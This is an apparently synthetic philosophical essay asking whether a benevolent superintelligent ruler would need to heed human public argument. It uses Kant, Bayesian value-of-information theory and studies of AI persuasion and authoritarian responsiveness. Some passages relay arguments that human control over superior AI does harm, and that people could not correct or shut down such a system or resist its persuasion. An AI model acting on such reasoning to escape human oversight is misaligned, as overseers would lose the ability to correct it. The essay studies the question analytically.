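# Why a superintelligent ruler would have little reason to heed human public argument

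## Kant's reasons for letting subjects argue

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), the Prussian philosopher, held that subjects owe their ruler obedience and that the ruler owes them the freedom to criticise his measures in print. He argued this partly on the grounds that rulers are human, so they make mistakes and can learn of them from people who write about them. If the ruler were instead an artificial intelligence that knew far more than all its subjects and meant them well, it might still let people publish whatever they liked, but it might not have any reason to take notice of what they published. Kant's argument is a good place to start on this question because he openly stated his assumptions about the ruler.

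A superintelligent ruler is an AI that has the final say over public decisions and is far better than any person or institution at nearly all intellectual tasks, though it need not be all-knowing. Benevolence is a further assumption, since intellectual skill may not come with good intentions. A benevolent ruler wants its decisions to go well for its subjects and has no wish to wrong any of them. This assumption sets aside malicious rulers, whose reasons for ignoring critics are easy to explain, and leaves the more puzzling case of a ruler that would change course at once if it thought its critics were right.

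Public argument means reasons for or against a rule or policy, put openly before everyone. A ruler can also learn from votes, private petitions and records of how people behave, but these are not public argument. To heed an argument is to let it count in the decision, so that it could change the outcome. This requires more than letting someone speak, but the ruler need not do what the speaker wants.

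### Argue, but obey

In December 1783 the Berlin clergyman Johann Friedrich Zöllner asked readers of the journal *Berlinische Monatsschrift* what enlightenment was, and complained that he had never found an answer. The question had practical importance, as Schmidt explains in *Kant and the Politics of Enlightenment* (2012). Frederick the Great of Prussia had eased censorship at the start of his reign, but chiefly for writing about religion. The dramatist Gotthold Ephraim Lessing thought the reform only allowed people to make idiotic remarks against religion, and called Frederick's kingdom the most enslaved land in Europe. Berlin's intellectuals were now debating how much further press freedom could go before it eroded the customs that held society together.

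Kant's reply, *What Is Enlightenment?*, appeared late in 1784. It defines enlightenment as people's emergence from an immaturity they have imposed on themselves, and immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without somebody else's guidance. To escape this immaturity, Kant argues, people need only the freedom to make "public use" of their reason, which means using it as a scholar writing for the reading public. This use must always be free. The state may tightly restrict the use a person makes of reason in a civic post, which Kant, contrary to ordinary usage, calls "private".

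In Kant's examples, an officer on duty carries out his orders without disputing them, but may afterwards publish an essay on the military's mistakes. A citizen pays his taxes, but may publish his objection that they are unjust. A pastor teaches his congregation the creed of the church that employs him, and publishes his doubts about it. Kant attributed this principle, "Argue as much as you please, but obey!", to one ruler, by whom he meant Frederick.

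Kant's term "scholar" was less exclusive than it sounds. Pasquarè (2021) argues in *University, Republic, and Morality* that a person qualified by speaking for himself rather than for the state, and by offering thoughts that rested on grounds anyone could share. The audience was everyone with the means and education to read print. Other interpreters, of whom John Christian Laursen is the most influential, think that Kant later narrowed the group of scholars to academics in *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798). Pasquarè replies that Kant never forbade clergymen, magistrates or physicians in that work to publish in their spare time. The dispute affects how many critics a ruler might hear from, but on either reading those critics give reasons rather than just state opinions.

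Kant used the reform of a church to show how public writing reaches the ruler. The existing order stays in force while citizens, above all the clergy, publish criticisms of its faults. Eventually public understanding advances enough for many scholars, though not necessarily all, to unite behind a proposal and bring it to the sovereign. He then protects the congregations that want the new order, without hindering those that prefer the old one. Sweet (2023), in *Kant on Free Speech*, points out that this speech has two directions, since writers first address one another and then send the crown only what they have come to agree on. The ruler therefore receives a proposal refined by years of mutual correction, which a king with a handful of ministers could hardly have carried out himself.

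In the same essay Kant warned monarchs against supervising what their subjects write about religion. A king who does so, even when he acts on his own best insight, invites the reproach *Caesar non est supra grammaticos* (Caesar is not above the grammarians). An emperor's rank gives him no authority over correct Latin, which is a matter for people who have studied it. The reproach has force because the powerful and the learned are usually different people. A superintelligent ruler would be both the most powerful and the most learned, so the reproach would have much less force against it.

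Kant thought that only a ruler with a large and disciplined army would dare to tell people to argue about whatever they liked; a free state would not. In *What is Enlightenment?* (1984), the French philosopher Michel Foucault described Kant's offer to Frederick as a "contract of rational despotism with free reason". On his account, the free use of reason would be the best guarantee of obedience, provided that the political principle people had to obey conformed to universal reason. A ruler could accept those terms without expecting to learn anything from his subjects. Kant took another nine years to explain what a ruler could learn from them.

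### Freedom of the pen

Religious controls tightened after Frederick died in 1786. In 1788 his successor's minister Johann Christoph Woellner issued one edict that bound the Protestant clergy to orthodox teaching and another that put religious books under a censorship commission. Kant had trouble with the censor over his own essays on religion. Schmidt relates that in 1794 the king threatened him with "unpleasant measures" and Kant promised to write no more on the subject. Kant later said the promise applied only during the king's lifetime. He had made his argument for criticising rulers in 1793, in the second part of an essay usually known as *Theory and Practice*. He directed the argument against the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, a defender of absolute sovereignty.

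Kant conceded a great deal to Hobbes. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), he argued that subjects have no right to rebel, even against a ruler who has become a tyrant. If the people had a right to judge that the ruler had gone too far, and the ruler disagreed, neither side could be judge in its own cause. Another head of state above the first would have to decide between them, and the same difficulty would arise one level up. He also argued that rebellion as a general practice would destroy the only condition in which people can have rights at all.

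Kant thought Hobbes was wrong to conclude that a sovereign can do his subjects no injustice. He accepted the claim if "injustice" means an injury that entitles the victim to use force, but found it "quite terrifying" as a general proposition. In his view, people have rights against the ruler that they could not give up even if they wished to, though they may not enforce them. Varden notes in *A Kantian Conception of Free Speech* (2010) that some interpreters take Kant's defence of free speech to be his only objection to Hobbes's absolutism, and find that choice odd.

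It is less odd once the problem is in view. Kant had given people rights and taken away every means of enforcing them, so he needed something to make the rights worth having. His answer was the freedom of the pen, the subjects' right to publish criticism of the ruler's measures while still obeying them. Laid out in order, the argument goes like this:

1. The subject may not resist the ruler.
2. A subject who may not resist must be able to assume that the ruler does not wish to wrong him.
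3. The subject still has his rights, and may judge for himself whether a measure violates them.
4. If a measure does seem to violate them, and the ruler means well, the cause can only be error, or ignorance of what the law would lead to.
5. A ruler who means well would put the matter right if he knew of it.
6. So the citizen must be free, with the ruler's own approval, to publish his opinion of the measure.

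Kant's fifth step is that forbidding publication keeps the ruler from learning about things he would correct if he knew of them, and so sets him at odds with his own purposes. Kant still required writers to stay within the bounds of respect for the existing constitution.

In step 2, the subject has to presume the ruler's good will because he has no other recourse. Kant did not claim to have observed it in kings. A benevolent superintelligent ruler has this good will by stipulation, so the argument is better supported in that case than it was in Prussia. But good will here means only that the ruler does not wish to do injustice. Kant considered a ruler who set out to make his subjects happy by his own lights, as a father does with small children, the "greatest conceivable despotism", however kind he might be. Stipulating benevolence therefore satisfies step 2 but does not answer Kant's objection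 to paternal rule.

Step 4 depends on the ruler being capable of mistakes, which Kant defended in a single sentence. He argued that to assume the head of state can never err or be ignorant of anything would imply that the ruler is divinely inspired and "more than a human being". That was enough in 1793, because nobody would have claimed this of Frederick William II. But a superintelligent ruler is "more than a human being" roughly by definition, so the implication is no longer absurd and doesn't refute the assumption.

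This remark is central to the question, but it implies only that an infallible ruler would be more than human. A mind can be far beyond any human mind and still get things wrong, as a superintelligent ruler, as defined, presumably would. Step 4 can therefore survive. Steps 5 and 6 are harder to defend because they rely on an assumption Kant had no need to state, that subjects can notice mistakes the ruler has missed. This is easy to assume of a human king, since he is one man and his subjects are many, live under his laws every day, and are about as likely to be clever as anyone in the palace. If the ruler out-thinks all of its subjects together, anyone making the argument has to show that those subjects would still catch what it overlooks.

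Kant accepted that subjects' complaints can fail because the ruler may know more than they do. Subjects may not call a war tax unjust merely because they think the war unnecessary, since for all they know it is unavoidable. *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the state may have legitimate reasons its citizens have not heard of. But citizens may protest a war levy that falls on some estate owners and exempts others of the same class, because the unfairness is visible in the law itself and a whole people could never agree to it. Under a superintelligent ruler, the complaints that lose their force because the ruler may know better would grow to include most disputes about what a policy will do.

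Sweet distinguishes two kinds of error that Kant may have had in mind. The ruler may lack facts about how his laws affect people, which is how she understands Varden's account. Or he may know the principle of right but misjudge whether a particular law conforms to it, a kind of mistake that people reduce only by reasoning together. Sweet prefers the second reading, though Kant's phrase, "error or ignorance of consequences," allows both. Her reading also has to deal with an earlier passage in which Kant says that a legislator can err about prudence but not about whether a law accords with right. She answers that the legislator cannot mistake the standard but can misapply it. The distinction matters for a superintelligent ruler because better measurement and forecasting could supply missing facts but would less obviously correct faulty judgment. Sweet, however, attributes faulty judgment to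 the limits of human understanding, so her account does not settle whether a different kind of mind would share it.

### The other jobs of public discussion

Kant said more than once that discussion informs the ruler. Near the end of the section on Hobbes, he asked how else a government could get the knowledge it needs for its own purposes. In 1798, in a passage Pasquarè quotes, he said that without the philosophers' objections the government would not be adequately informed about what would benefit or harm it. Discussion can inform a ruler only as long as the subjects' writings contain something the ruler doesn't already know.

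Kant also gave public discussion other purposes, and not all of them have this weakness. He held that freedom of the pen was the only safeguard of the people's rights. Niesen (2018), in *Kant and Rawls on Free Speech in Autocracies*, regards the defence of individual rights as the core of Kant's account of political speech, for autocracies as much as for republics. It is hard to say how far this defence depends on the ruler being ignorant. A published complaint cannot force anyone to act, so it seems to protect rights mainly by informing a ruler who would want to know, which again assumes he does not know already. Yet according to the Stanford entry, without freedom of the pen the people could not claim any rights at all. Being able to state a claim gives a person a certain standing, even before a ruler who already knew about it.

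Subjects also need discussion to satisfy themselves that the force used on them is lawful. In matters of universal human duty, Kant held, each individual needs to be convinced of this by reason, or he would be in contradiction with himself. This reason concerns the subjects' ignorance rather than the ruler's, so it applies even if the ruler's laws are flawless. Publishing the ruler's reasons may not be enough, because people who are not allowed to reply have a poor way of finding out whether those reasons are good.

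Another reason is that public argument helps the public grow out of immaturity, the theme of the 1784 essay. It also helps the individual writer. *Kant on Enlightenment*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Kant*, connects the moral right to publish with each person's need to test his opinions against other people's, since everyone tends to think his own ideas are free of mistakes. These reasons apply even if the ruler is right about everything.

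Kant's last reason for letting subjects argue is public order. He thought that people have a natural calling to communicate with one another, especially about what concerns mankind as a whole, and that they will do it in secret if a state demands obedience without allowing them a spirit of freedom. If governments let people talk openly, he thought, secret societies would disappear. His Berlin readers will have known what he meant. The Wednesday Society was a secret society that had been debating the meaning of enlightenment before Kant's essay came out, and its members included Zöllner and the king's physician.

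Informing the ruler is the only one of these functions that plainly depends on the ruler's ignorance. It also gives a ruler the most direct reason to heed an argument as well as permit it. A government could let its people write, and watch them mature and their secret clubs dissolve, without changing any law because of what they wrote. Kant did not have to separate permitting argument from heeding it, because his ruler, being human, had something to learn from the reading public.

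## The argument that a far wiser ruler need not listen

If the ruler is no longer ignorant, Kant's case for the freedom of the pen no longer explains how publishing a complaint would lead to a change in the law. The ruler can do at least four things with a public argument, and how much this gap matters depends on which of them its subjects want.

Suppose the ruler plans to flood a valley for a reservoir, and a resident publishes a pamphlet against the plan. The ruler permits the argument if it neither stops the pamphlet nor punishes the writer. It hears the argument if it reads and understands the pamphlet. It heeds the argument if the pamphlet could change its decision, whether or not it does. It obeys if it drops the plan because the writer told it to.

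The dispute is about whether a superintelligent ruler would have reason to heed public argument, not whether it would permit, hear or obey it. Permitting and hearing are separate, since a king can permit pamphlets he never reads, and his censor reads all of them but permits very few. Kant never asked for the obedience that a binding referendum imposes on a government. A superintelligent ruler could permit and hear public argument with almost no effort, reading every pamphlet on the day it came out and sending each author a long, courteous reply. Its subjects might find this hard to tell apart from heeding.

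A very able ruler can respond well to reasons and still have no need to heed the people who offer them. Suppose the pamphlet warns that the valley floor is porous and the reservoir will leak. If the ruler had already worked this out and allowed for it, the reason counted in the decision, but the pamphlet made no difference and could not have made any.

### The premises

The case against heeding is short:

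1. A ruler has reason to heed public argument only if it may learn something from the argument or is under pressure to heed it.
2. A superintelligent ruler already has whatever the argument contains, or can produce it more cheaply than by waiting for people to write it.
3. Nobody can put a superintelligent ruler under pressure.
4. So a superintelligent ruler has little reason to heed public argument.

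The conclusion is that the ruler has "little" reason, rather than none, because premise 2 is a generalisation and a pamphlet might occasionally contain something new. Making the ruler benevolent does not give it more reason to heed the pamphleteer. A ruler that cares about the people in the valley wants to make the best decision for them, and if heeding them would not improve the decision, its benevolence gives it no reason to heed them.

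Premise 1 treats argument as useful only for what it teaches or for the threat behind it. Someone who thinks that a decision has no authority over people unless their reasons had a chance to affect it will reject this premise, however well informed the ruler is. Those who value discussion for how it benefits the participants have less reason to object to the argument.

Premise 2 is harder to assess because arguments vary so much in content. A pamphlet may contain a fact, an inference, a statement of what its author wants, or a judgment that a plan is unfair. Whether the ruler already has all of this depends on several questions. How much can one more argument be worth to a ruler that knows more than its author? Do many people, each knowing a little, together know things the ruler does not? Could the ruler find its own errors without human critics? Do people's arguments show what they want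 in a way that their votes and habits don't? Would a ruler that knew more about everything else also know more about right and wrong? If the ruler falls short on any of these points, it has something to learn from its subjects. Premise 3 is about power, and the behaviour of existing governments offers some evidence on it.

### A Prussian precedent

A version of this argument was official policy in Prussia in 1784, the year Kant's essay on enlightenment came out. Frederick II, whom Kant credited with telling his subjects to argue as much as they pleased, issued a written ruling that year, which Jürgen Habermas quotes in his history *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*. Frederick declared that private persons had no right to pass public judgment on the actions and laws of sovereigns, their officials or their courts. He said they were incapable of it because a private person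 "lacks complete knowledge of circumstances and motives".

Frederick went further than the numbered argument, which concludes only that the ruler may disregard criticism. He used his subjects' ignorance as a ground for forbidding it. His reasoning was also weak. The same rescript barred private persons from printing reports they had obtained, so the state was helping to produce the ignorance he complained of. And a person without complete knowledge may still know something useful. Frederick claimed to know things his subjects didn't, but to justify ignoring them he needed to show that he knew everything they did, which would have been an absurd claim for an eighteenth-century king.

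A superintelligent ruler wouldn't need the secrecy. Even if it published every document and explained every motive, its subjects would still be at a disadvantage, because they could do much less with the information. But its defenders can also make Frederick's mistake, by showing how much the ruler knows that people don't, when premise 2 requires that people know nothing useful that the ruler doesn't.

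Frederick II wrote in his *Essay on Forms of Government* that a sovereign needs exact and detailed knowledge of his country's strengths and weaknesses. He compared the sovereign to the head of a body, who must use his eyes and brain on behalf of all his people. Earlier Prussian policy had fitted this picture by having the state supply reasons to the reading public. According to Habermas, when a gazette in Halle began to carry learned articles in 1729, the king at the time ordered professors of law, medicine and philosophy to take turns sending the editor notes, so that scholars would inform the public of useful truths.

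Yet in the same essay Frederick told rulers to remember that they are men like the least of their subjects, and said that a sovereign should be able to account for his stewardship to the citizens at any moment. Such an account seems pointless if the citizens cannot judge it.

### Deferring to AI and handing over to it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a modern version of this argument, addressed to the people who know less. According to his principle of epistemic deference, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. Bostrom introduces the principle while discussing how to choose such a system's values. He would delegate part of that work to the system itself, because it "may see past the errors and confusions that cloud our thinking".

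This is advice about what people should believe, and it does not follow that the superintelligence should ignore them. A patient may be right to defer to her doctor, but the doctor should still ask where it hurts. The conclusion that the ruler need not listen also requires premise 2, that people's dissent gives it no information it hasn't already allowed for. Deference might help to make that premise true, because people who defer on everything stop forming opinions of their own, and their pamphlets then only repeat the ruler's views.

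*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, June 2026) argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs, which could surpass them in virtue, intellect and speed. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. Apart from the AIs' virtue, his case rests on how hard the coming decisions will be and how quickly someone will have to make them. For example, future technology might let small groups threaten whole civilisations, and answering a threat might require a faster decision than any human could make.

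The point about speed strengthens premise 2. Kant's church reformers might need years to agree on a proposal. A ruler that can work out a comparable proposal in an afternoon has a reason not to wait, even if theirs would be good.

Adelstein does not want the handover yet. He first wants strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, along with stable preferences, real skill at philosophy, a willingness to revise their values, and a record of good decisions in less important jobs, such as running a company. They should also show "immense cognitive superiority" before they take over most decisions. Until then, people should decide in consultation with AI. He compares this period to the time in chess when a human and a computer together could beat a stronger computer. After this period, he thinks human control does harm. He compares it to giving a "rank amateur" a veto over the moves of Magnus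 Carlsen, the Norwegian grandmaster, which would not improve Carlsen's play.

A veto, though, would force the ruler to obey humans. Carlsen would lose games if he had to obey the amateur, but only a little time if he had to listen. The comparison is a good argument against human control, but it supports ignoring humans only if the amateur never notices anything Carlsen has missed. That is nearly true in chess, partly because both players can see the whole board. A government's subjects each see a small part of society, and the ruler may not have examined all of those parts. Adelstein himself expects that the AI will *usually* be right when human and AI judgments conflict. A benevolent ruler would want to know about the exceptions if it had a practical way to identify them.

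### What current systems can do

Nobody has built a superintelligent ruler, but experiments have compared how well AI systems and people argue. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. The AI's opponents included laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when they chose their own issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last study, it was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

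The researchers also looked for the source of the AI's advantage by giving the experts a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments. The AI still won, but the coached experts matched it when the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths. Its lead seems to have come mainly from giving people more information more quickly.

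This is decent evidence for the part of premise 2 about time and effort. A ruler that wanted to see the arguments against its reservoir could have an AI write them, and would get more material, sooner, than from the best human advocates. The experiments are not evidence for the other part, that the ruler already has whatever people would have told it. They measured how much conversations changed people's views, and a persuasive message may be false or leave out what matters most. They also did not test whether the debaters knew anything the AI did not.

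They do bear on premise 3. Public pressure usually builds as critics win people over, and a ruler that argues better than any critic could talk to those people first, one at a time. Even if it did so honestly and with excellent reasons, the opposition would shrink before it was large enough to put pressure on anyone.

### Governing minds like one's own

People also need to know when to apply pressure. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always tacitly assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Some theorists require a government to justify itself with reasons that citizens can follow. Others require that citizens be able to contest its decisions, or at least to judge its record. Each of these requirements can be met only if citizens can evaluate what the government is doing.

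Rost tests the assumption on an imagined superintelligence that holds a limited constitutional mandate, which humans can revoke, and that at least tries to fulfil it. He asks six things about it:

- whether its authority is legitimate;
- whether it answers for its actions;
- whether people can correct it or shut it down;
- whether they are free of any uncontrolled power to interfere with them;
- whether decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them;
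- whether the wider system would survive its failure.

He finds structural failures on four of these. Better institutions might fix two of them, the failure to keep decisions local and the failure to survive a breakdown. He thinks the other two, the lack of legitimacy and the lack of freedom from uncontrolled power, call for new political theory.

His comparison with central banks shows why the checks on a superintelligence would fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but its governor must still testify to legislators who have economists on their staff, and politicians can appoint somebody else. With a superintelligence, every check would depend on whether the overseers could assess its performance, and by hypothesis they could not do this well. People who delegate a task normally try to monitor whoever carries it out, but here the system would understand its overseers far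 better than they understood it.

Rost regards this as a problem and does not advocate ignoring a ruler's subjects. But if he is right, his argument supports premise 3 without relying on armies or police. People who cannot tell a bad decision from a good one that looks bad will protest against both, so the ruler could learn little from their anger.

He considers the objection that his result is circular, since he takes his tests from democratic theory and applies them to something defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that he has not rigged the tests, because they give varied results for existing institutions. That reply is incomplete. People understand all of those institutions well enough to argue about them, so the varied results don't show how fair the tests are to something people cannot understand. In his other, better reply, he grants that the tests rest on democratic commitments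 and says that the failures show how far those commitments depend on comparable minds.

It is also unclear how much of a superintelligence's reasoning people could follow. Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better tools might expose, from reasoning that no human could follow even if it were exposed. He expects the second kind because he thinks a system limited to thoughts people can follow would lose its advantage. But much of that advantage might come from speed and breadth, and people can often follow an argument they would never have found. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's lead disappeared once it was held to human speed and length, which suggests that the lead did not depend on reasons the debaters couldn't understand, though a far more capable system may be different.

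### What pressure does to a government

A field experiment in China offers some direct evidence on why unelected officials respond to the public. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu posted requests for help on the web forums of 2,103 county governments. Each came from a fictitious man. He and his wife had both lost their jobs, and he was supporting a sick mother and a son at school. His neighbourhood committee had turned him down for Dibao, a cash benefit for poor households, and he asked the county to help him get it.

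The researchers randomly assigned each county one of four versions. One contained only the request. Each of the other three added one sentence, saying either that people around him had the same trouble and would work out what they could "do together", that he would have to report the matter to higher officials, or that he was a long-standing and loyal member of the Communist Party.

| Version of the request | Effect on the reply rate |
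|---|---|
| Request only | 32% replied |
| Hint of collective action | up 10 percentage points |
| Threat to tell higher officials | up 8 points |
| Claim of party loyalty | up 4 points, not statistically significant |

The hint of collective action was so mild that most people who commented on the design beforehand doubted it would have a detectable effect. It also raised the share of counties that replied publicly from 21% to about 32%. The threat to complain to the officials' superiors had a smaller and less certain effect on public replies, perhaps because officials preferred to settle such matters quietly.

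A superintelligent ruler with the final say has no officials above it and need not fear that a crowd will end its rule or spoil its career, so neither of the threats that worked in China would work on it. Nearly a third of the counties replied without any threat, but it would be wrong to attribute all of those replies to good will, since the offices that handle such posts are assessed on how quickly and fully they deal with them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that officials may respond out of benevolence, but their experiment was not designed to show how many do. It shows that pressure makes governments more responsive, but it did not test how a ruler would behave if it felt no pressure and cared about its people.

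The experiment also differs from public argument, because the man was asking for a benefit and gave no reasons for changing a policy. The researchers counted any reply that was not automatic, including a request for more details, so their measure was closer to whether he was heard than to whether he was heeded. A superintelligent ruler could answer every such letter within a second, and the sender could not tell from the reply whether the ruler had heeded him.

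Chen and colleagues connect their results with earlier research, which found that Chinese censors removed discussion of collective action under way but allowed criticism of the government, because it contains information the government needs. The censors acted on both reasons in premise 1, by keeping speech the state could learn from and removing speech that might put pressure on it. A ruler with nothing to learn from critics would lose that motive for sparing them, though it would also have little motive to silence them if it had nothing to fear from them.

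Some designs would restore pressure on the ruler to listen. Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems might check one another, and Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments might require the leading companies' AIs to agree on a plan before they act. A citizen whom one system ignored could then complain to another, much as the man in China threatened to do. But the other system would need a reason to heed him, and if it also already had all the information he could give it, he would be no better off. Adelstein would also like an early handover to be reversible, with a legal process for people to take back control. If that worked, it would put real pressure on the ruler, who would no longer have the final say.

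Subjects would have one more way to influence a benevolent ruler. It would care about unrest even if unrest could never remove it from power, because riots injure people and resentment makes them miserable. If flooding the valley would leave its inhabitants bitter for a generation, the ruler would count that against the plan. But it would consider how strongly people felt, whatever their reasons, so a foolish pamphlet backed by an angry crowd would influence it more than a sound one that nobody had read.

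## What one more argument is worth to a ruler that knows more

A ruler that feels no pressure from its subjects would heed a pamphlet only for what it might learn. Decision theorists measure this as the value of information, which is how much better someone can expect a decision to turn out if they learn something first.

Pettigrew (2024) gives an example in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. A person thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to her whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out averages 7, so she stays in. Now suppose she can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If it is, she stays in and gets 8. If it isn't, she goes out, which now averages 10. Dry weather is twice as likely as rain, so she can expect about 9.3 if she looks first, which makes looking worth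 about 1.3 to her. Looking can still leave her worse off, because on a windy day she learns, correctly, that it isn't raining, goes out, and gets 6 instead of 8.

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that such disappointments never outweigh the gains in expectation. If evidence costs nothing, a decider can expect to do at least as well by looking at it before she chooses, and better if there is some chance that it will change her choice. The proof, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out step by step, is short. Without the evidence, the decider has to pick one act to cover every result she might have seen. With it, she can pick the best act for each result separately. Write *f(j, k)* for what act *j* contributes to her expected benefit through the cases where the result is *k*. Then

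$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The left side is the value of choosing after looking, and the right side is the value of choosing without looking. The left can't be smaller, because someone who has looked can still pick the same act whatever they saw. Torsell points out that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a very similar argument in 1931.

The proof holds however much the decider already knows and however little her informant does. So epistemic asymmetry, the gap in knowledge between ruler and ruled, cannot by itself make an argument worth less than nothing. A foolish pamphlet does no harm to a ruler that gives it the weight it deserves. This is true even if the pamphlet's claims are false, because the ruler's evidence is the fact that somebody wrote it.

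The theorem holds only if the decider revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard method, and does not count the same evidence twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, modelled a person who receives advice from an AI and overlooks that they both drew on some of the same facts. Informative advice can make that person's decisions worse. A ruler that counted ten reprints of one pamphlet as ten independent pieces of evidence would make the same mistake. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, showed that the theorem also does not carry over to deciders whose probabilities are imprecise, such as "somewhere between 90% and 99%". But knowing far more than its subjects does not create these problems in how a ruler handles evidence, and a very able reasoner should, if anything, be good at spotting repeated evidence.

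### Copies and independent reports

Good's theorem allows for a pamphlet to be worth nothing, and the American statistician David Blackwell worked out when that happens. A pamphlet has no value if it is a "garbling", a noisier copy of information the ruler already has. Suppose the ruler has a geological survey of the valley that is right 80% of the time about whether the ground is sound. A critic reads the published result and carelessly gets it backwards one time in three. His pamphlets will be right 60% of the time, but they are useless to a ruler that has seen the survey, because any disagreement with it shows only that he misread it.

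QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* compares two signals with these rates of accuracy. Blackwell's result is that one signal is a garbling of another exactly when every decision-maker, whatever her aims, could do at least as well with the original. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he proved that a garbling is never better than the original, but he could prove the converse only for questions with two possible answers. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a general proof, after two other mathematicians had settled the case of experiments with finitely many outcomes.

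Much political writing is probably garbling, since people get most of their facts about policy from official figures and from journalists who summarise them. A ruler that published more would make this more common, because its critics would quote it more.

Critics can still add something when the ruler's information is better than theirs on every subject, provided that their mistakes are independent of the ruler's. Blackwell's theorem ranks signals for somebody who must choose one of them, but the ruler can use both. Imagine a second critic who, like the careless reader, is right 60% of the time, but who has never seen the survey and goes by the water levels in the valley's wells. If the ruler began with no view either way and the survey found the ground sound, it would be 80% sure. This critic's disagreement would lower that to about 73%, and his agreement would raise it to about 86%.

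Amin and colleagues use "marginal value" to mean the value a source adds to the information a decision-maker already has. They prove that this can be any multiple, from zero upwards, of what the source would be worth alone. In one of their medical examples, a disease is so rare that neither the doctor's observations nor the AI's analysis could justify treatment alone, but the two together could. A ruler's information and a critic's can combine in the same way, so people's information doesn't necessarily lose value as the ruler learns more.

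### A critic who is right 60% of the time

Now suppose the ruler is 99% sure the reservoir's dam will hold, or odds of 99 to 1. An independent critic who is right 60% of the time says it will fail. He would predict failure 40% of the time if the dam were sound and 60% of the time if it weren't, so the ruler should multiply its odds by 40/60. They fall to 66 to 1, or about 98.5%. If he had agreed with the ruler, the odds would have risen to 148.5 to 1, or about 99.3%.

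Whether half a percentage point matters depends on what is at stake. The ruler should build if the odds that the dam will hold are greater than the ratio of the harm from a collapse to the benefit from success. If a collapse would do 50 times as much harm as a sound dam would do good, odds of 66 to 1 are still good enough, so the critic could not have changed the decision even though the ruler adjusted its beliefs fairly. If a collapse would do 80 times as much harm, the dissent does change the decision, because 99 to 1 is good enough and 66 to 1 isn't.

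| Harm from a collapse (benefit of a sound dam = 1) | Confidence needed to build | Decision without the critic | What the critic can change | Value of hearing him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.0% | build | nothing | 0 |
| 80 | 98.8% | build | dissent stops the dam | 0.084 |
| 120 | 99.2% | don't build | agreement allows the dam | 0.114 |
| 200 | 99.5% | don't build | nothing | 0 |

The figure in the second row comes from the cases in which the critic dissents. There is a 39.6% chance that he dissents and the dam is sound, and a 0.6% chance that he dissents and it isn't. Counting a successful dam as 1, building regardless would gain 0.396 on average and lose 80 times 0.006, or 0.48. By listening to him, the ruler avoids the difference, which is 8.4% of what a successful dam would bring and a lot to get from a man who is wrong two times in five.

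Dissent is therefore still valuable when the ruler is nearly sure and needs to be surer. The more confident the ruler, the higher the stakes must be for dissent to change its decision. At 9,999 to 1, the same dissent would lower the odds to 6,666 to 1, which would matter only if a collapse were between 6,666 and 9,999 times as bad as success was good. Few decisions are like that, but they include some of the ones people would most want a ruler to get right. The third row also supports what Amin and colleagues found. The critic's approval is worth something to the better-informed ruler, but a ruler that knew nothing about the dam, and put its chances at 50%, would be only 60% sure after hearing it and would never build because of it.

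The calculation assumes that the ruler knows how reliable the critic is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied a decider who doesn't know this about her adviser. In their model a human decides and an AI advises, but the mathematics is the same with the roles reversed. If the decider knows the adviser's quality, any advice that isn't wholly redundant helps. If she doesn't, she can still have a rule for using his advice that could never leave her worse off than ignoring him, if she is confident that his views have at least some connection with the truth and that the two of them don't tend to make the same mistakes. If they do tend to, she can have such a rule only if her own information is noisy enough to compensate. A superintelligent ruler's information would not be very noisy, so even a slight tendency to make the same mistakes as its critics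 could leave it without such a rule.

Byun and Wilder also found that the errors of people and language models tend to overlap on real forecasting and social science questions. Telling the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it. A cautious ruler would therefore have some excuse for discounting the opinions of strangers, though less if it had kept a record of whose past warnings came true.

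Good added that his result holds "provided that the cost is negligible". Reading would take a superintelligent ruler almost no effort, but delay is likely to matter more. If waiting a year would use up a tenth of the dam's benefit, the ruler should not wait that long for a critic whose argument is worth 8.4% of that benefit. It should still read the argument if the critic has already published it.

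### When a child corrects the plan

The critic of the dam gave testimony. The ruler moved its odds because people like him are right 60% of the time, and if they were right only half the time, his dissent would have had no weight. With an argument, the ruler can check the reasoning directly. Suppose a child points out that the reservoir plan counts the same water twice, once for the farms and once for the town. The ruler can confirm this by looking at the two entries, without knowing how often children are right about reservoirs, though her age might affect whether it bothers to look.

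Most pamphlets contain both testimony and argument. For example, a resident might write that her well runs dry every August and that the valley floor must therefore leak. The ruler may have to take her word about the well, but it can assess her argument about the floor for itself.

According to orthodox Bayesian theory, however, the child has taught the ruler nothing. That theory requires a rational mind to be certain of every logical truth, so a mind that had all the figures would already have drawn every conclusion from them. If this accurately described a superintelligent ruler, pure argument would be useless to it and only people's testimony could help.

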